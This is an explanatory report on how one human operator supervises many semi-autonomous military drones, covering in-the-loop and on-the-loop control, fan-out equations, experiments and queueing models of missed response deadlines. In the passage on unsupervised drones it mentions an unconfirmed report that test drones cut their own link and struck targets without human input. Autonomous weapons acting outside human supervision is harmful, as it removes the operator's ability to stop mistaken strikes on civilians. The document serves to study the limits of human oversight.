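# One Operator, Many Drones: Human-on-the-Loop Supervision of Swarms and Its Limits

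## What one person supervising many drones is asked to do

In human-on-the-loop supervision, machines carry out a task by themselves while a person watches and can stop or redirect them. With military drones, this usually means one operator oversees several aircraft at once. The aircraft fly their own routes and search the ground with onboard computers. The operator approves, redirects or stops what the software proposes, but does not steer each aircraft or watch its video.

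A swarm is a group of drones or ground robots that share information and divide tasks among themselves under group-level commands. Roboticists often use the word more narrowly. In *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015) describe a swarm's behaviour as emerging from local rules that each robot applies to its surroundings and neighbours, without an explicit plan for the whole. They still see work for a person, who can spot where the automation falls short, provide information the robots cannot get, and pass on a change of goals.

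Armies want one operator for many drones partly because they are short of people. Even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*. The idea of one operator for several drones predates the war in Ukraine. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) responded to a Pentagon call for research on when a single pilot might control several aircraft. Ukraine now does much of the practical work on this. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, reports that the Ukrainian unit Lasar's Group assigns a whole raid to one operator to save manpower. The founder of Swarmer, a Ukrainian software company, claims a smaller saving in Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming*, saying that a mission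 that used to take nine people now takes three.

The other reason is jamming. A pilot who steers by live video needs a radio link for the whole flight, and jammers attack that link. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, because the drone no longer depends on constant manual control and stable communications. This can conflict with supervision, because a drone that can finish its attack without a link may finish one that the operator would have liked to call off.

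Large swarms are still mostly an ambition. In blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026), the deputy commander of Ukraine's armed forces says the country's swarm projects are "not yet large-scale", and the head of one Ukrainian drone-autonomy company calls swarms overrated.

### One detection, from camera to strike

The simplest case is a strike by a single semi-autonomous drone. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* (in Vietnamese) describes one near the Russian-held village of Borysivka. Scouting had found signs of a Russian drone crew in abandoned warehouses, and jamming had brought down two ordinary piloted drones on the way. A pilot with the call sign Lipa then flew a quadcopter called Bumblebee towards the site. His navigator, Bober, sat beside him, compared the camera image with a digital map and confirmed the target. Lipa flipped a switch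 to hand control to the software. The drone dived and lost its link to the crew close to the ground, but it kept the warehouse on camera and hit the outer wall.

So two people gave their whole attention to one aircraft and one building, and they knew beforehand what they were looking for. Now give one person twenty drones, and let the fourteenth of them pass a truck parked beside a wood. (Twenty is a figure for illustration. The Straits Times describes a combat group of one scout and two bombers under a single operator.)

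The sequence starts with the camera image. A pilot with one live feed has watched the whole approach, including the farmhouse a few hundred metres back and the direction the truck came from, but nobody has watched the feed from drone 14. Its onboard computer goes through the frames, and when part of an image resembles something in the software's training data, the software marks that part and labels it "truck". CSIS puts the range of this onboard detection at about one kilometre on average in combat, up from 300 metres. The label identifies the class of object, but not who owns the truck or who is in it. If the software overlooks a truck that a pilot might have noticed, the operator never sees it.

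Drone 14 then sends a confirmation request so the operator can judge the detection. The request might contain the label, a map position and a detection thumbnail, which is a small still image cropped around the truck. Sending this instead of continuous video saves bandwidth, but the crop may leave out the farmhouse.

Supervising many drones also changes how the operator makes each judgement. Bober had only one question to decide and had followed it for the entire flight. A supervisor of twenty drones has to switch to the truck from another drone's request and work out where drone 14 is and what it was doing there, possibly with more requests waiting.

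The command then has to reach the drone within the response window, the time in which it can still change what the drone does. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers CSIS's one kilometre in 36 seconds. In the Swarmer system that *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low-contact, high-autonomy drones* describes, the operator can transmit to the swarm only once a minute, a limit meant to protect it from enemy interference. Under that limit, many commands would arrive too late if drones flew straight at whatever they detected, so the drones would have to wait or the operator would have to settle the targets beforehand. The drones in another Ukrainian system, Pasika, do wait. The Straits Times reports that they fly to an area and circle there until someone orders them to strike targets the operator has identified.

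A different aircraft may carry out the strike. Drone 14 could be an unarmed scout, and SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* reports that the bombers in Swarmer's groups coordinate among themselves which goes first. In that case, the operator's approval applies to a target rather than a particular aircraft, and to withdraw it the operator has to reach whichever drone is on its way.

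### In the loop and on the loop

This kind of work is generally called supervisory control. A person sets goals for automated machines, monitors them and steps in when needed. Cummings and colleagues use the engineer Thomas Sheridan's definition, in which the operator interacts with the computer "intermittently" and the computer runs the process in between.

A drone under human-in-the-loop control does not strike a target until the operator approves that strike. Under human-on-the-loop control, it can strike without approval while the operator watches and can stop it or send it elsewhere.

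Management by consent and management by exception differ in what happens if the operator does not respond. Under management by consent, drone 14 attacks only if the operator agrees, while under management by exception it attacks unless the operator objects in time. Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, places both on a five-level scale. Consent is the third level, where a program selects the target and a human must approve it. Exception is the fourth, where the human has a restricted time to veto. Sharkey's ideal is the first level, where a person with full awareness of the target area deliberates before any attack.

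The difference matters most when the operator is busy. Suppose drone 6 has a problem that takes a minute to sort out, and the request about the truck arrives and expires in that minute. Under consent, the truck survives and the army may have lost a target, while under exception, the truck is destroyed without anyone having looked at it.

Both designs have problems. Management by consent keeps the operator involved in everything, and Cummings and colleagues warn that the number of tasks can overload a person supervising several aircraft. Management by exception reduces the tasks but encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept automated suggestions without enough checking or to miss what the automation did not flag. Cummings and colleagues think a veto can work well for shutting down a nuclear reactor that is close to danger, but they call the same scheme dangerous in military command,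 where the situation is far more uncertain.

An operator can also be both in the loop and on the loop with the same swarm. Swarmer's chief executive, Alex Fink, told AFP that the company's drones deploy in an area autonomously, and then either pilots attack by hand or operators select targets for the drones to attack, blue News reports. In the second case, the operator is on the loop for the flight and in the loop for the choice of target, so the term "on the loop" is clear only when it is tied to a specific decision. Official definitions don't remove this difficulty. The Pentagon's definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), counts weapons that an operator can override as one kind of autonomous weapon, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*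 says that people routinely conflate the categories.

Some drones appear to have no supervisor. Ukrainian analysts who examined Russia's V2U found no communication parts for operator control, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Small Wars Journal (2026) discusses an unconfirmed report that ten drones in a test around mid-2024 cut their own link, searched for targets and struck without human input. Both cases would belong at Sharkey's fifth level, where there is no human supervision.

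### Three jobs with one name

"Supervising" twenty drones can mean tasking the group, keeping it running, or judging targets, which are quite different kinds of work. In *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, Sycara and Lewis help explain why the difference matters by classifying work according to how the operator's effort grows as robots join the team. They borrow the notation that computer scientists use for the running time of algorithms. Some commands take the same effort however many robots there are, and are O(1). Other work grows in proportion to the number of robots, n, and is O(n). Work in which the robots depend on one another can grow faster still, O(>n).

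Tasking can be O(1). For example, the operator can draw a box around a wood on the map, and that takes one command whether there are two drones or two hundred. This works only if the robots have a good deal of autonomy and the goal is simple, such as searching an area or holding a formation. If the operator personally sets the waypoints so that several drones reach a target at the same moment, changing one route means changing the others, and the work moves into the third class.

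Keeping the group running means attending to batteries, collisions and lost vehicles. Cummings and colleagues describe the control of a drone as nested loops: keeping it in stable flight, navigating, and managing the mission and its sensors, with health monitoring alongside. If the inner loops fail, the outer ones fail too, and a busy operator neglects health monitoring first. They attribute numerous crashes of the Predator, an American drone with a crew of two, to operators who got these priorities wrong or had too much to attend to. One person can therefore supervise many aircraft only if software does nearly all of the flying and navigation. Models of fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once, mostly describe the operator's remaining work, which is going from one robot in difficulty to the next.

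A Ukrainian cargo system gives the operator the first two jobs but not the third, since nobody has to decide whether a truck is military. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes how the operator marks an area on a map and the software calculates routes for the whole group and prevents collisions. The operator switches between drones with one click and flies each by hand only in the last minutes of its flight. The drones take off one after another, so those last minutes need not coincide, which probably makes the operator's work easier. The ministry credits the system with doubling one battalion's deliveries within a month, though it does not say how many drones each operator had.

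That decision is the third job, and Sycara and Lewis give approving targets as an example of O(n) work, which grows in proportion to the number of drones. The load depends more on the number of detections, though, since one drone above a column of vehicles can produce ten requests while twenty above empty fields produce none. An operator could approve "all trucks in this area" with one command, but would do so without judging any individual truck.

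Automation also takes over some of the operator's jobs more than others. Swarmer's founder, Serhiy Kupriienko, told Reuters in 2024, in an interview carried by NDTV, that it was "virtually impossible" for humans to manage a swarm of 10 or 20 drones. His solution was software that runs the group while a person approves strikes. This relieves the operator of most of the first two jobs but leaves the third, which grows with every detection. A claim that one person "controlled" a hundred drones may therefore be true of tasking but not apply to decisions about targets. One controller at a time ran missions with up to 110 drones in exercises of OFFSET, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, but the work that ZME Science reported was mainly directing the drones.

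### What a supervisor needs in order to change the outcome

The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* lists three conditions for on-the-loop supervision. The operator needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a means of intervening, such as a communication link. Eklund's *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a Swedish defence research report, gathers the elements that recur across the debate and includes a fourth condition, that the operator understands the weapon and can predict what it will do.

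The operator needs relevant evidence, which for the truck means an image that shows the vehicle and its surroundings well enough to tell an army vehicle from a farmer's. A sharper image doesn't help if it shows the wrong detail. The operator also needs enough time to look, decide and answer within the response window, after allowing for whatever else is waiting. They need to understand what the system will do next, including whether drone 14 will circle or attack if they don't answer, and whether a rejection applies to this truck or only to this drone's attempt on it. Finally, they need a link that can carry their order to the drone that is about to act.

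Nominal oversight is supervision in which any one of these is missing. It exists on paper, but the person cannot change the outcome in the way it assumes. The process can look normal, with the operator pressing "approve" and the computer logging the answer, even though the thumbnail was too small for anyone to tell what kind of truck it showed. Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, had this sort of case in mind when they denied that pressing a "fire" button when a computer indicates, without clarity or awareness, amounts to human control in any substantive sense. SIPRI (2020), the Stockholm peace research institute, raises the wider worry that autonomy can separate a human decision to use force from its consequences in time, space and understanding.

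Consent protects against running out of time or losing the link before approval, because drone 14 leaves the truck alone unless the operator approves. It doesn't protect against poor evidence, since the operator can still approve the wrong truck. After approval, an operator who sees a family walk up to the truck needs time and a working link to stop the drone, just as under exception. Getting better evidence can also make the other conditions harder to meet, since live video takes longer to watch than a thumbnail and needs more radio bandwidth.

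Several kinds of evidence bear on how often one person can meet all four for many drones. Mathematical models estimate how many robots an operator can attend to and how long requests wait. Laboratory experiments measure what people get right and wrong on simulated missions, and the OFFSET exercises put a commander in charge of real machines outdoors. Reports from combat describe actual use, often in the words of the companies selling the systems, while inquiries into air-defence accidents record what happened when supervisors failed to stop a mistaken engagement. Researchers have also tested remedies. The legal argument is about whether a person who approved the mission controlled the strikes that followed, which measurement alone cannot settle.

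## Models of how many robots one person can handle

Most models of an operator's capacity treat supervision as dividing time among robots. Each robot works alone for a while before it needs the operator, who can attend to other robots in the meantime. Fan-out is the number of robots one person can keep working this way. The idea comes from research on ground robots, most of them simulated and searching mazes, and researchers later applied it to aircraft.

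### How many interactions fit into one neglect time

The basic equation calculates fan-out, the number of robots one operator can handle, from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time (NT) is how long the operator can leave a robot alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator must then attend to the robot to restore acceptable performance. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) derives fan-out by counting how many interactions fit into one neglect time.

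Suppose, purely for illustration, that a drone can search for 120 seconds before it needs a new instruction, and that the operator takes 20 seconds to work out and send one. The operator deals with drone 1 and leaves it. The next 120 seconds have room for six interactions of 20 seconds each, so the operator deals with drones 2 to 7, and by then drone 1 needs attention again. Fan-out (FO) is those six plus drone 1:

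FO = NT/IT + 1 = 120/20 + 1 = 7

The schedule would not work with an eighth drone, because each drone would spend 20 seconds of every round below the acceptable level while waiting its turn.

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich derive an equivalent equation from the fraction of the operator's time that one robot takes up. That fraction is IT/(NT + IT), and fan-out is one divided by it. Here the fraction is one seventh, so seven drones take up all of the operator's time.

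Crandall and colleagues' rule for teams of different robots is that one person can manage the team only if each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. If one of the seven drones could work unattended for only 60 seconds, one person could not manage the team, because attending to the other six takes 120 seconds.

They call the pair of values, NT and IT, a robot's neglect tolerance. It depends on the task and surroundings as well as the machine, and a stricter standard of acceptable performance or more cluttered ground shortens the neglect time. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot down, which doesn't help if the search has to finish quickly. Greater autonomy doesn't always help either. They imagine a robot that runs alone for a long time but takes its orders as statements in formal logic, so the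 work of writing the orders cancels the gain. A fan-out figure therefore means little without the standard of performance used to measure it.

### Why Olsen and Wood replaced neglect time with activity time

Neglect time was hard to measure. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, first tried putting a simulated robot at a random place in a maze, giving it a random goal and timing it until it got stuck. These times were too long to fit the equation because, as videotapes showed, users saw dead ends coming and redirected the robot before it reached them. Users also often gave the robot short, safe goals because they didn't trust it to solve small problems, and they spent time watching it when it didn't need their attention.

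Olsen and Wood switched to activity time (AT), which runs from a user's command until the robot stops making progress or gets another command. A robot under anxious observation is active but not neglected, and this is the main difference between the two measures. The equation becomes:

FO = AT/IT

Activity time (AT) is O × IT + NT, where IT is interaction time, NT is neglect time, and O is the share of the interaction during which the robot is also working. Driving a car has an O of 1, because the car moves while the driver steers, but its neglect time is close to zero. Its activity time is therefore barely longer than its interaction time, which correctly implies that a person can drive one car. A factory robot has an O of 0 because it stands still during setup, but it may then run for months.

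This equation omits the "+ 1", but the two versions differ less than they appear to. If the drones in the example keep searching while the operator instructs them, activity time is 140 seconds and fan-out is again 7. If they hover during the instruction, activity time is 120 seconds and fan-out is 6, which is the number of drones working at any moment while the seventh receives instructions.

### What the maze races showed

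Olsen and Wood tested the equation by having people send simulated robots through mazes to touch hidden targets. They first paid students individually, but some students collected the money without trying very hard. So they put eight people in a room at identical workstations and ran races for cash prizes. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the software measured fan-out as the average number that were active.

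Olsen and Wood used three types of robot with the same controls. The "simple" robot drove straight at its goal and stopped at any obstacle. The "bounce" robot bounced off obstacles and kept trying to get closer to the goal, and the "plan" robot could see a short distance around itself and plot a path. Nobody can time the thinking that goes into an interaction, so they divided activity time by fan-out and called the result interaction effort. If the equation is right, interaction effort should depend on the controls and therefore be the same for all three robots.

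In the first competition, fan-out rose from 1.46 for the simple robot to 2.94 for the bounce robot and 5.11 for the plan robot. Interaction effort was 3.06, 2.77 and 2.88 respectively, with no statistically significant difference. Reducing the obstacles from 35 to 22 per cent of the maze raised the plan robot's fan-out to 9.09. When Olsen and Wood shrank the display so that people had to scroll around the maze, interaction effort rose by 25 to 46 per cent, depending on the robot.

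This is good evidence that smarter robots, easier terrain and better screens let one person keep more robots busy, but it is weaker evidence for the equation itself, because the quantities are not independent. The average number of active robots is the number of commands, multiplied by the average activity time each command produces, divided by the length of the run. Dividing activity time by that average gives roughly the time between commands, so a steady interaction effort mostly means that people gave commands at a steady pace whichever robot they had. Measuring interaction time separately would have tested the equation more rigorously.

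In a fourth competition, Olsen and Wood varied the robots' speed and found that each interaction took more effort when people were running more robots. The slowest bounce robots had a fan-out of 4.44 and an interaction effort of 3.51, while the fastest had 1.62 and 2.53. Olsen and Wood explain this by splitting interaction time into four parts: checking the robots and choosing one, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem, and entering the command. The first two take longer when there are more robots. An interaction time measured on one drone is therefore probably too short for a supervisor of twenty, and the fan-out calculated from it is too high.

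### Adding the time robots spend waiting

The basic equation describes an operator who turns to each robot at the moment it needs help. In practice two robots may need help at once, or the operator may not notice that one does. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, identify three kinds of waiting:

- Waiting during an interaction: the operator is already dealing with the vehicle, but hasn't yet decided what to do or sent the command.
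- Waiting in a queue: the operator is busy with another vehicle.
- Waiting because of lost awareness: the vehicle needs help and the operator hasn't realised it.

They leave the first kind inside interaction time, where it already belongs, and add the other two together as waiting time (WT). Their equation is:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each interaction in the illustrative case comes after 20 seconds of waiting, fan-out falls from 7 to 120/(20 + 20) + 1 = 4, although the drone and the time needed to instruct it are unchanged.

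Cummings and Mitchell put data from a simulation of four aircraft into both equations. Including waiting time lowered predicted capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on how much the software helped the operator. The drop was 36 per cent under management by exception, where the software armed and fired automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Most of the waiting came from operators not noticing that an aircraft needed them, which happened even under management by exception. The percentages are rough because the study had only 12 participants, three for each version of the software.

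The equation treats the two kinds of waiting alike, although they affect the operator differently. Time is lost when nobody notices that drone 5 is circling uselessly. But when drone 5 is in a queue, the operator is working on drone 4, and the equation has already counted that work as drone 4's interaction time. Cummings and Mitchell justify adding the wait by arguing that the vehicle should have been getting attention during it. They offer the result as a more conservative upper limit, not a forecast of how many vehicles a person could control.

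Waiting time also depends on the size of the team, so nobody can use it to work out how many drones an operator can handle without already knowing roughly how many the operator has.

### When the equations predicted too few robots

*Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) tested both equations on teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. Twelve people used the robots to get objects out of a maze in eight-minute sessions, and lost a point for every robot still inside at the end. To pick up an object, they had to find a named city on a US map, a task that stood in for identifying something in a video image.

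People collected more objects as the team grew to six robots, and then no more. They also lost more robots in the larger teams. Crandall and Cummings put the true fan-out between four and six. The table gives their average times, in seconds, with the fan-out that follows from them by arithmetic. (For two robots the paper gives 2.45 from the basic equation, which doesn't match its own averages.)

| Robots in the team | IT | NT | WT | NT/IT + 1 | NT/(IT + WT) + 1 |
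|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2 | 22.3 | 8.7 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 16.9 | 36.6 | 26.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 15.8 | 44.7 | 45.0 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 15.7 | 52.2 | 67.6 | 4.3 | 1.6 |

The basic equation gives a different estimate for each team because people left robots alone for longer when they had more of them. The equation with waiting gives nearly the same estimate for every team, but it is less than half the number of robots people managed.

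Part of the explanation is that the equations and the score measured success differently. The equations treat waiting as failure, or at least as a drawback, while a robot that was often idle could still raise the score by occasionally bringing out an extra object. Each robot spent about a third of its time waiting in the four-robot teams and more than 40 per cent in the six-robot teams. Larger teams also took up more of the operators' time. On the table's averages, operators were dealing with some robot for about 74 per cent of the session with two robots and 93 per cent with eight.

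Whether four to six is the right number of drones per operator therefore depends on what happens while a drone waits. A scout that circles for a minute before it gets its next search area has lost a minute. If its request concerns a truck about to drive into a village, the operator may have lost the chance to decide. A score averaged over a session does not show this difference.

People who took longer to find cities tended to score lower, and several participants thought this task had decided how well they did. So even in a maze game, the city search, which stood in for recognising something in an image, limited the result.

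### What the robot can do and what the operator thinks it can do

In the most recent revision, *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) return to the trouble Olsen and Wood had with neglect time. They argue that neglect time mixes up how long a robot can operate on its own with how long the operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, which they call potential fan-out. The fan-out a person achieves falls further below that limit as the gap between the operator's estimate and the robot's ability grows.

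Take the drone that can search alone for 120 seconds. If the operator believes it is good for only 60, and goes back to it every minute, the basic equation gives 60/20 + 1 = 4 drones instead of 7. Nothing is wrong with the other 60 seconds of autonomy, except that the operator doesn't use them. An operator who believes the drone is good for 200 seconds makes the opposite mistake and leaves it idle for 80. (The numbers are again only an illustration, and the equation is the old one.)

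Perkins and colleagues compared their model with the two most common fan-out models. Both older models overestimated fan-out, and the new one was more accurate. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), a follow-up in a different test domain, confirmed the improvement. It also found that the new model stays within a limit when researchers correct it for measurement error, whereas the older models have no such limit.

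This result and Crandall and Cummings's opposite finding, that the predictions were too low, can both hold because the equations are sensitive to how a researcher measures the inputs. Crandall and Cummings measured neglect time in actual use, so it was shorter when an operator went back to a robot early. They also compared the prediction with the team size that scored best, counting idle robots. A neglect time based only on the robot's ability, like the one Olsen and Wood first tried, will be longer and raise the prediction. A fan-out equation seems safer for comparing two designs tested in the same way than for deciding how many drones a soldier should have.

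An army that buys drones with better autonomy won't get the full benefit until its operators know what the drones can and can't do. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025), a dissertation with three experiments, concludes that scalability depends on the match between the robots' capability and how people allocate their attention, not on autonomy alone. Operators can also trust the software too much. Someone who trusts it completely will reach a high fan-out, but may do so partly through automation bias.

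Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, object that the standard model assumes the operator moves from robot to robot in sequence and loses no time to false alarms. A drone's confirmation request takes up interaction time whether the drone has found a tank or a haystack.

### When leaving a swarm alone improves it

All these equations assume that a robot's performance declines when nobody attends to it. Some swarms instead improve for a while when left alone. *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) uses the term "neglect benevolence" for the benefit of letting a swarm settle before giving it another command. The term applies to swarms in the roboticists' narrower sense.

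In one simulation, 40 robots moved across open ground looking for coloured targets. The operator could give the whole swarm a heading, but each robot misread it by a random amount. Every two seconds, each robot averaged its heading with those of the neighbours it could sense, so the group gradually agreed on a direction. A new heading brought the errors back and restarted the averaging. An operator who kept correcting the swarm could therefore keep it from settling, and parts of it might break away. Breaking away mattered because a target counted only when at least six robots detected it together.

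Twenty-one people tried the task with and without a radio delay of ten seconds each way. With the delay, they gave about 18 headings on average instead of 28, and the swarm stayed better connected. Walker and colleagues take this as considerable support for neglect benevolence. The support is indirect, though, because they didn't tell anyone to wait. People also found fewer targets with the delay, an average of 16.7 of the 40 against 19.9 without it. When a display predicted where the robots would be, people found 18.9 despite the delay, while still giving only about 19 headings. Waiting held the swarm together, but the experiment doesn't show that waiting by itself led people to more targets.

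Sycara (2016) presents neglect benevolence as an exception to the assumption that a neglected system gets worse. In such a swarm, the best moment for the next command may not be the earliest one, so an operator needs to know the shortest sensible wait as well as the longest. Waiting might even free the operator for other work, but a request about a particular truck doesn't become easier to answer once the swarm has settled into formation.

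### One command for many drones

The equations also apply only to independent robots. Crandall and colleagues define independence strictly, so that no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's. A swarm breaks both conditions by design, since one drone can take over another's search area and the group's spacing depends on all its members. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* places fan-out in the O(n) class of operator effort described by Sycara and Lewis, because one person attends to each robot in turn. Group commands move tasking into the constant-effort class, O(1).

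*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes a military swarming system, explains the gain in terms of fan-out, because sending one command to many robots cuts the interaction time per robot. If the illustrative 20-second instruction goes to a group of ten drones, which then search together for 120 seconds, the operator spends two seconds per drone instead of 20. Seven such groups fit into the schedule, so one person can task 70 drones. With groups of a hundred, the total would be 700, but it would be a poor measure of the person's capacity. In *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), an online study in which people steered large swarms of simple robots, some tasks showed no plateau, the team size beyond which extra robots stop helping.

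Judging targets doesn't shrink in the same way. Put all 70 drones in a single group, so that the operator spends only 20 seconds of every 140 on tasking and has 120 left. Suppose each drone sends a confirmation request once every ten minutes, and the operator needs 15 seconds to look at an image and decide. About 16 requests then arrive in every 140 seconds, and the operator has time for eight. The other eight go unanswered even though the tasking is easy, and doubling the size of the group would double the requests without adding a second to the tasking. (Requests that arrive in bunches and expire make matters worse, which is a problem for queueing theory.)

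Better system design could reduce this load. If five drones photograph the same truck, software can combine their detections into one request, and the operator loses nothing by judging the truck once. The load therefore depends more on the number of separate targets than on the number of drones. Better images might also shorten the 15 seconds. But two different trucks would still need two decisions, unless the operator gave blanket approval for "all trucks in this area."

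Perkins's dissertation extends the new fan-out model to group commands, which large teams need, and finds that they have a measurable drawback. The operator loses observability (the ability to see what an individual robot is doing) and directability (the ability to change it). An operator can often do without both when tasking an area search, but needs them to call off a single drone that is diving at the wrong vehicle.

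*Live Document*, an online survey of human–robot interaction, reports that some researchers consider the question of how many robots one person can handle ill-formed when the robots mainly gather information, as scouting drones do. It also mentions the compromise of asking how many people it takes to manage a given number of robots efficiently.

Measured fan-out can include robots that are active but doing the wrong thing, which matters more when they pursue targets than when they navigate mazes. Olsen and Wood counted a robot as active if it was moving, which was reasonable because their robots always moved towards the user's goal. Olsen and Goodrich warn that such measures can mislead, because a robot can approach its target at full speed while driving into a dead end. A drone flying towards a farmer's truck that the software has labelled as military would also count as active and add to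 the operator's fan-out.

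## Queues, deadlines and lost radio contact

The fan-out equations use averages, but each confirmation request has its own deadline. Suppose a drone photographs a truck and has 30 seconds before it must attack or fly on. Whether the operator can decide in time depends on how many requests are already waiting, how long each one takes, and whether the radio link works. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, estimates how often the answer comes too late.

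### The operator as a server

A queueing model treats the operator as a "server" who handles one request at a time. *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme, 2009) cites earlier models of this type for pilots reading cockpit instruments and for air traffic controllers.

The arrival rate is the number of requests that arrive per minute. Service time is how long the operator takes to judge one request. Multiplying the two gives utilisation, the share of time the operator is busy. The time to answer a request is its wait in the queue plus its service time.

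Queues form even when utilisation is well below 100 per cent, because requests arrive at irregular intervals. If two arrive three seconds apart, the second has to wait, even if the operator was idle for the previous ten minutes. As utilisation nears 100 per cent, the operator has less spare time to clear the backlog, and waits grow steeply. Above 100 per cent, the queue grows for as long as requests keep coming at that rate.

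This example uses assumed figures, not trial data. Each drone sends a request every four minutes on average, and the operator takes 15 seconds on average to judge one. Each drone takes up 15/240, or 1/16, of the operator's time, so utilisation with N drones is N/16. That is about 69 per cent with 11 drones and 100 per cent with 16. The response window is 30 seconds, the same as the veto period in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation.

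In the simplest queue, requests arrive at random and service times follow an exponential distribution, which means many short judgements and a few long ones. If S is the mean service time and ρ is utilisation, then:

Mean time to an answer = S/(1 − ρ)

Share of answers later than t seconds = e^(−t(1 − ρ)/S)

With 11 drones, the mean time is 15/0.3125 = 48 seconds, and about 54 per cent of answers miss the window. The last column of the table shows the results if every judgement takes exactly 15 seconds instead.

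| Drones | Utilisation | Mean time to an answer | Answers later than 30 s | The same, if every judgement takes exactly 15 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 20 s | 22% | 4% |
| 8 | 50% | 30 s | 37% | 18% |
| 11 | 69% | 48 s | 54% | 38% |
| 14 | 88% | 120 s | 78% | 70% |
| 15 | 94% | 240 s | 88% | 84% |

The assumption that judgement times are exponentially distributed matters most for small groups of drones. Under it, about 14 per cent of judgements take longer than 30 seconds, so an operator would miss some deadlines even without a queue. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021), which uses the same distribution for people remotely supervising automated cars, acknowledges that it can be unrealistic because service rarely takes zero time. With 14 or 15 drones, the choice of distribution hardly matters because nearly all the delay comes from the queue.

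That paper also covers several supervisors sharing one queue. With the example's figures, two operators sharing 22 drones would answer in 28 seconds on average instead of 48, because one can take the next request while the other is still working on a hard one.

The example also assumes that the operator never rests, takes requests in order and answers even those that have expired. Each drone is assumed to keep searching and sending requests while an earlier request waits. If each drone instead stopped until it had an answer, and its four minutes restarted then, the mean time with 11 drones would fall to about 31 seconds, but the group would search less ground.

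Random arrival is probably the most generous assumption, because military vehicles often travel together. Suppose four drones reach a convoy at the same moment and each photographs a different truck. Even if the operator has nothing else to do and takes exactly 15 seconds per truck, the answers come after 15, 30, 45 and 60 seconds, and the last two miss the window. Utilisation averaged over the hour might still be 25 per cent. An army that sizes its crews by average workload will therefore overload them when several drones reach a convoy at once.

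### How well the models predicted real operators

Nehme built a computer simulation of the queue and compared its results with those of 74 people who each supervised five simulated vehicles online for ten minutes. When a vehicle reached its destination, the person panned and zoomed a camera view to find a named object, such as a car or a swimming pool. Each search took about 24 seconds, and people had to divide their attention between searching and other jobs, such as steering vehicles around threats.

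The simulation reproduced the average waiting times, utilisation and scores to within the experiment's margins of error. This was a fairly easy test, because Nehme had taken the simulation's input timings from the same sessions. He then used the timings from a team of three aircraft and two underwater vehicles to predict results for other teams. The predictions held for five identical aircraft, but for a team with three kinds of vehicle they put utilisation too low and the score too high. People in that team were less busy, at 54 per cent utilisation against 64, and took longer over each search, 27.6 seconds against 24.4. The predicted waiting time was right only because a second error, about the order in which people would do jobs, cancelled the first.

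Waiting time was also the output that changed most when Nehme put errors into the service times. In the worked example, if judging a truck takes 18 seconds instead of 15, the mean time to an answer with 11 drones rises from 48 seconds to 103. If it takes 24 seconds, the operator reaches 100 per cent utilisation with ten drones. A planned crew may therefore be unable to keep up if the service times measured in the laboratory are a few seconds too short.

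A simple queue also leaves out the waiting that Cummings and Mitchell traced to operators not noticing that a vehicle needed them. *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010), which appears to draw on the same 74 people, found that operators took longer to attend to a vehicle when their utilisation was high. Adding these delays to the simulation made its predictions more accurate. Nehme found that people in one team responded more slowly when they were 30 to 40 per cent busy than when they were moderately busy, so too little work may also cause delays.

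In another model, the service time depends on how busy the operator has been. The survey *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) reports that Savla and Frazzoli, who devised the model, found that the queue stays stable at the highest arrival rates if software gives an idle operator a new task only when utilisation is at or below a threshold. This may protect the operator from overload, but drone 14's 30 seconds keep counting down while the software holds back its request.

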